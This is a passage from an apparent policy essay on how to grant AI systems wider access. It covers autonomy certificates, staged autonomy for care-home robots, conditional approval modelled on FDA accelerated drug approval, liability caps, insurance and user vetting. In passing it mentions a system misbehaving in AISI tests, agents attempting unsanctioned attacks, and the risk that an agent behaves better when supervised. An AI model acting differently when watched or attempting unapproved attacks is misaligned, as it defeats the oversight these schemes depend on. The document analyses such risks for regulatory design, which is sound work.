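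The developer gives a third party a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The third party runs its own private tests. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate for that level, which other developers and agents can read. New tools or a new working environment can invalidate the certificate, though the third party could renew it quickly after a minor update.

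The paper suggests finding the level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. If the agent passes, it is at level five. If it fails, a person or another AI system gives it a little more help in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. The method is expensive because an agent at the lowest level needs five rounds.

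This method can confuse a lack of skill with a lack of autonomy. A clumsy agent that never asks before acting would fail the early rounds and get a low autonomy level, although it may be more dangerous to leave unsupervised than an agent rated higher. The evaluator should also test what the agent does when the user refuses or doesn't answer. Requiring approval adds little safety if users approve everything, and the paper notes that an agent that needs one click to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none.

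### Earning autonomy through supervised work

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe a scheme for robots in which supervised work opens the next level. Both write for Wybe Labs, the company that drafted the scheme. Permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. In their example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts under supervision. It may work more independently after it meets four conditions:

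- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours
- at least 98% compliance with its fallback procedure, which includes moving to a safe position and calling a person
- no unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or near miss

A minor injury or near miss suspends the permission automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. Automatic withdrawal of permission is the scheme's best feature, because nobody has to decide to restrict a robot the care home has come to rely on.

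Four hundred hours is rather thin evidence, however. The limit allows one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows would still pass about 41% of the time, and a robot exactly at the limit would fail 26% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 400 hours without a serious injury would only support a rate below one injury in 133 hours. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds empirically. The site operator also helps decide whether to grant the permission, and may save a supervisor's wages when the robot graduates.

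Four hundred copies of an AI agent could log 400 hours in one hour, before any slow-developing problem appeared. An hours requirement adapted for AI agents would therefore have to count independent tasks and also set a minimum period.

### Conditional permission and the drug record

Under conditional permission, a developer may move a system to the wider tier now but must supply the missing evidence by a set date. The FDA has had a similar arrangement for drugs, called accelerated approval, since 1992. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence of benefit, such as a change in a laboratory measure that probably predicts that benefit. The company agrees to complete a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

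Companies often miss the agreed date for confirmatory trials. In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) found that 54 of 100 trials they examined, all completed or due by September 2021, were late. Companies had fulfilled 27 of the late requirements, typically a year after the deadline, and another 24 were still open, typically 1.8 years after it. Deshmukh and colleagues add that companies face few consequences for delay.

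The US health department's inspector general found some much longer delays. According to its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 104 of the 278 approvals up to the end of 2021 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of these had missed an original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

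*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favorable picture. It covers only the 30 unconfirmed approvals that were more than 3.2 years old and counts 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time according to revised deadlines. A regulator that keeps moving deadlines can report good compliance while the evidence is still missing.

A failed trial doesn't reliably end an approval either. For diseases other than cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports that 9 of 86 required trials failed to confirm that the drug worked. Those nine trials covered eight approved uses. Three won regular approval through other trials, and only one lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after receiving it. Enforcement looks better for cancer drugs. *Factors in Time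 to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that by August 2024, 61% of 166 approved uses had gained regular approval, 18% had been withdrawn and 20% were still waiting.

Regulators may also accept a weaker case for approval when they can make the approval conditional. In a sample of 24 accelerated approvals, the HHS Office of Inspector General found three that the FDA had granted despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

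Early access has nevertheless helped many patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. So conditional permission can bring large benefits even when enforcement is poor, if a few of the products are very good.

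Accelerated drug approval is probably too hopeful a precedent for AI. The evidence missing at approval is mostly about whether the drug works, and most of the risk falls on a seriously ill patient who may have few alternatives. With an AI system, what remains unknown is mostly the harm to people who never chose to use it. A year's delay would also take up half of a model's two-year commercial life.

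The drug record suggests how to make conditions work better. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years when a confirmatory trial had already started by the time of initial approval, and 5.6 years when it hadn't. Part of the difference may be that companies that started early were better prepared. A December 2022 law gave the FDA more power to insist on an early start and required companies to report progress every six months. It also sped up withdrawals, which had been slow and legally constrained, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

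For AI, the evaluator should likewise start testing before the wider tier opens. Permission to deploy in that tier should lapse on the due date unless the developer has supplied its evidence, so that the regulator doesn't have to bring a case to close it. As with renewals, the permission could continue if the developer was on time but the evaluator was late.

### Liability protection as a reward

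A government could let developers release systems without a certificate but reward those that obtain one. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose capping liability for developers that obtain certification from a federal body. The proposal follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. They think such a cap could persuade AI developers to document their safety practices even if mandatory certification is politically infeasible.

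The developer submits its safety records and, if the federal body is satisfied, gets the cap. Certification doesn't change access, so the wider tier can be open throughout. If the developer lost its certificate, it would lose its protection, but the tier wouldn't close as a result.

Whether a developer would wait for a certificate depends on what it could lose in court. In the earlier example of an irreversible release, a system has about a 1.9% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster over 24 months. A developer with $10 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is about $192 million. Capping liability at $1 billion for certified systems would reduce this to $19 million, saving the developer $173 million if certification doesn't change the risk. If waiting three months cost the developer $300 million in revenue, it would release without the certificate. A developer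 with less than $1 billion of assets would gain nothing from the cap.

With the cap, victims would also get $1 billion, unless public money made up the difference, instead of the up to $10 billion they could otherwise have recovered from the larger developer. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that capping liability does not limit the risk of harm.

Voluntary certification might have some legal force even without a cap. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can require more than an industry usually does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly had none. If certification became cheap and credible, a court might similarly find that a developer should have obtained it.

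### Insurance or a bond for uncertified release

Another design would let a developer open the wider tier without a certificate if it bought insurance or deposited a bond, money it would forfeit if the system caused harm. The tier would close if the coverage ended, and the developer would get the bond back once an evaluator certified the system.

Saparning predicts that insurance would be the strongest means of enforcement, because operators would find it hard to run a system that nobody would insure. This reasoning holds for a hospital whose contracts require insurance. But a rich developer could bear the risk itself, so the law would have to make insurance compulsory.

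The amount of insurance the law requires strongly affects a developer's incentive to wait for certification. The hosted system in the earlier example causes $100 million of expected harm a month. Insurance for the whole $100 billion loss would cost at least that much each month, so a developer would buy it only if early access was worth more. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, the price could fall to about $10 million a month. The developer would then have little reason to wait, and 90% of the possible loss would be uninsured. Insurers may be unwilling to cover the full amount.

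Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and there are few from frontier AI. Victims would have to show what caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues note that this is already difficult in medicine, where a court may not be able to tell a doctor's error from a fault in the AI system the doctor used. Insurance therefore suits frequent, traceable losses, such as deleted files or failed transactions, much better than an engineered pandemic.

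### Vetting users

A developer can also open a capability to some people without establishing that it is safe for everyone. Applicants submit proof of identity and perhaps of employer and purpose. The developer gives those it approves access to the more capable version and closes their accounts if they misuse it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works roughly this way. Users are still restricted by default, but checking an applicant can take days, while evaluating a system takes months.

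Even accurate vetting makes many mistakes in a large population. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them intend harm, and the developer rejects 90% of those and 5% of everyone else. The developer would then admit ten malicious users and reject 4,995 honest ones. Keeping out 90 malicious users would be a big improvement if the danger was fraud, but it might not be nearly enough if one user could start a pandemic. Attackers can also steal an approved account, so the developer has to keep monitoring use after approval.

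Vetting users doesn't help when the system misbehaves without a malicious user, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, so a developer that wants to give vetted users an autonomous agent still needs evidence about how the agent behaves.

### A split default

These designs can fit into a split default. Irreversible releases and systems at the highest capability levels stay restricted until an evaluator certifies them, and everything else is permitted until an evaluator objects. In the earlier cost comparison, restriction was worthwhile at a lower chance of danger when nobody could recall the release or the possible loss was very large.

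| Case | Default | What the developer submits | What is open meanwhile | What closes access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a hosted chatbot | Permitted | Notice and its own test results | The whole wider tier | An adverse finding or overdue evidence |
| Open-weight release | Restricted | The weights | A hosted version | Nothing, once the weights are public |
| Agent with strong cyber capabilities | Restricted | A working agent and records of supervised tasks | Access for vetted defenders, with human approval of outside actions | An unsanctioned attack or an unapproved change |

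The chatbot in this example answers questions somewhat better than before, but it has no new tools and stays below the highest capability level. Its developer could release the update on the day it notified the evaluator and keep the previous version ready in case the evaluator found a problem. Because developers would have a reason to understate a model's capability to get this treatment, an outsider should run a short test to confirm which default applies, even if the full evaluation comes later.

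An open-weight release needs a different test because users can remove the safeguards. The evaluator should remove them first, add the tools that users are likely to add, and then look for dangerous capabilities. The public can use a hosted version during the evaluation. If the hosted version provides 80% of the benefit, a three-month wait for the weights costs $114 million in the earlier example instead of $570 million. But a hosted version doesn't help people who need to run the model privately or modify it, and it needs separate permission if the model is at the highest capability level.

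Restricting every set of published weights would also cover thousands of small, harmless models, so the rule needs a capability threshold below which anyone may publish weights, like Toh and Jain's learning tier. Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights private altogether, whereas a split default would allow the weights to be released if the evaluator found no dangerous capability.

The developer hosts the cyber agent and can withdraw it, but an attack may be over before that happens. Vetted defenders could use the agent while a person approved each action that reached outside their own network. To support a claim that the agent attempts fewer than one unsanctioned attack per 10,000 tasks, the evaluator would need about 30,000 independent tasks without an attempt. Defenders running 1,000 tasks a day could supply those in a month, as long as the agent didn't behave better because it was supervised.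 The evaluator should count every attempted attack, including those a person blocked, since users in the wider tier might approve the same action without reading it.
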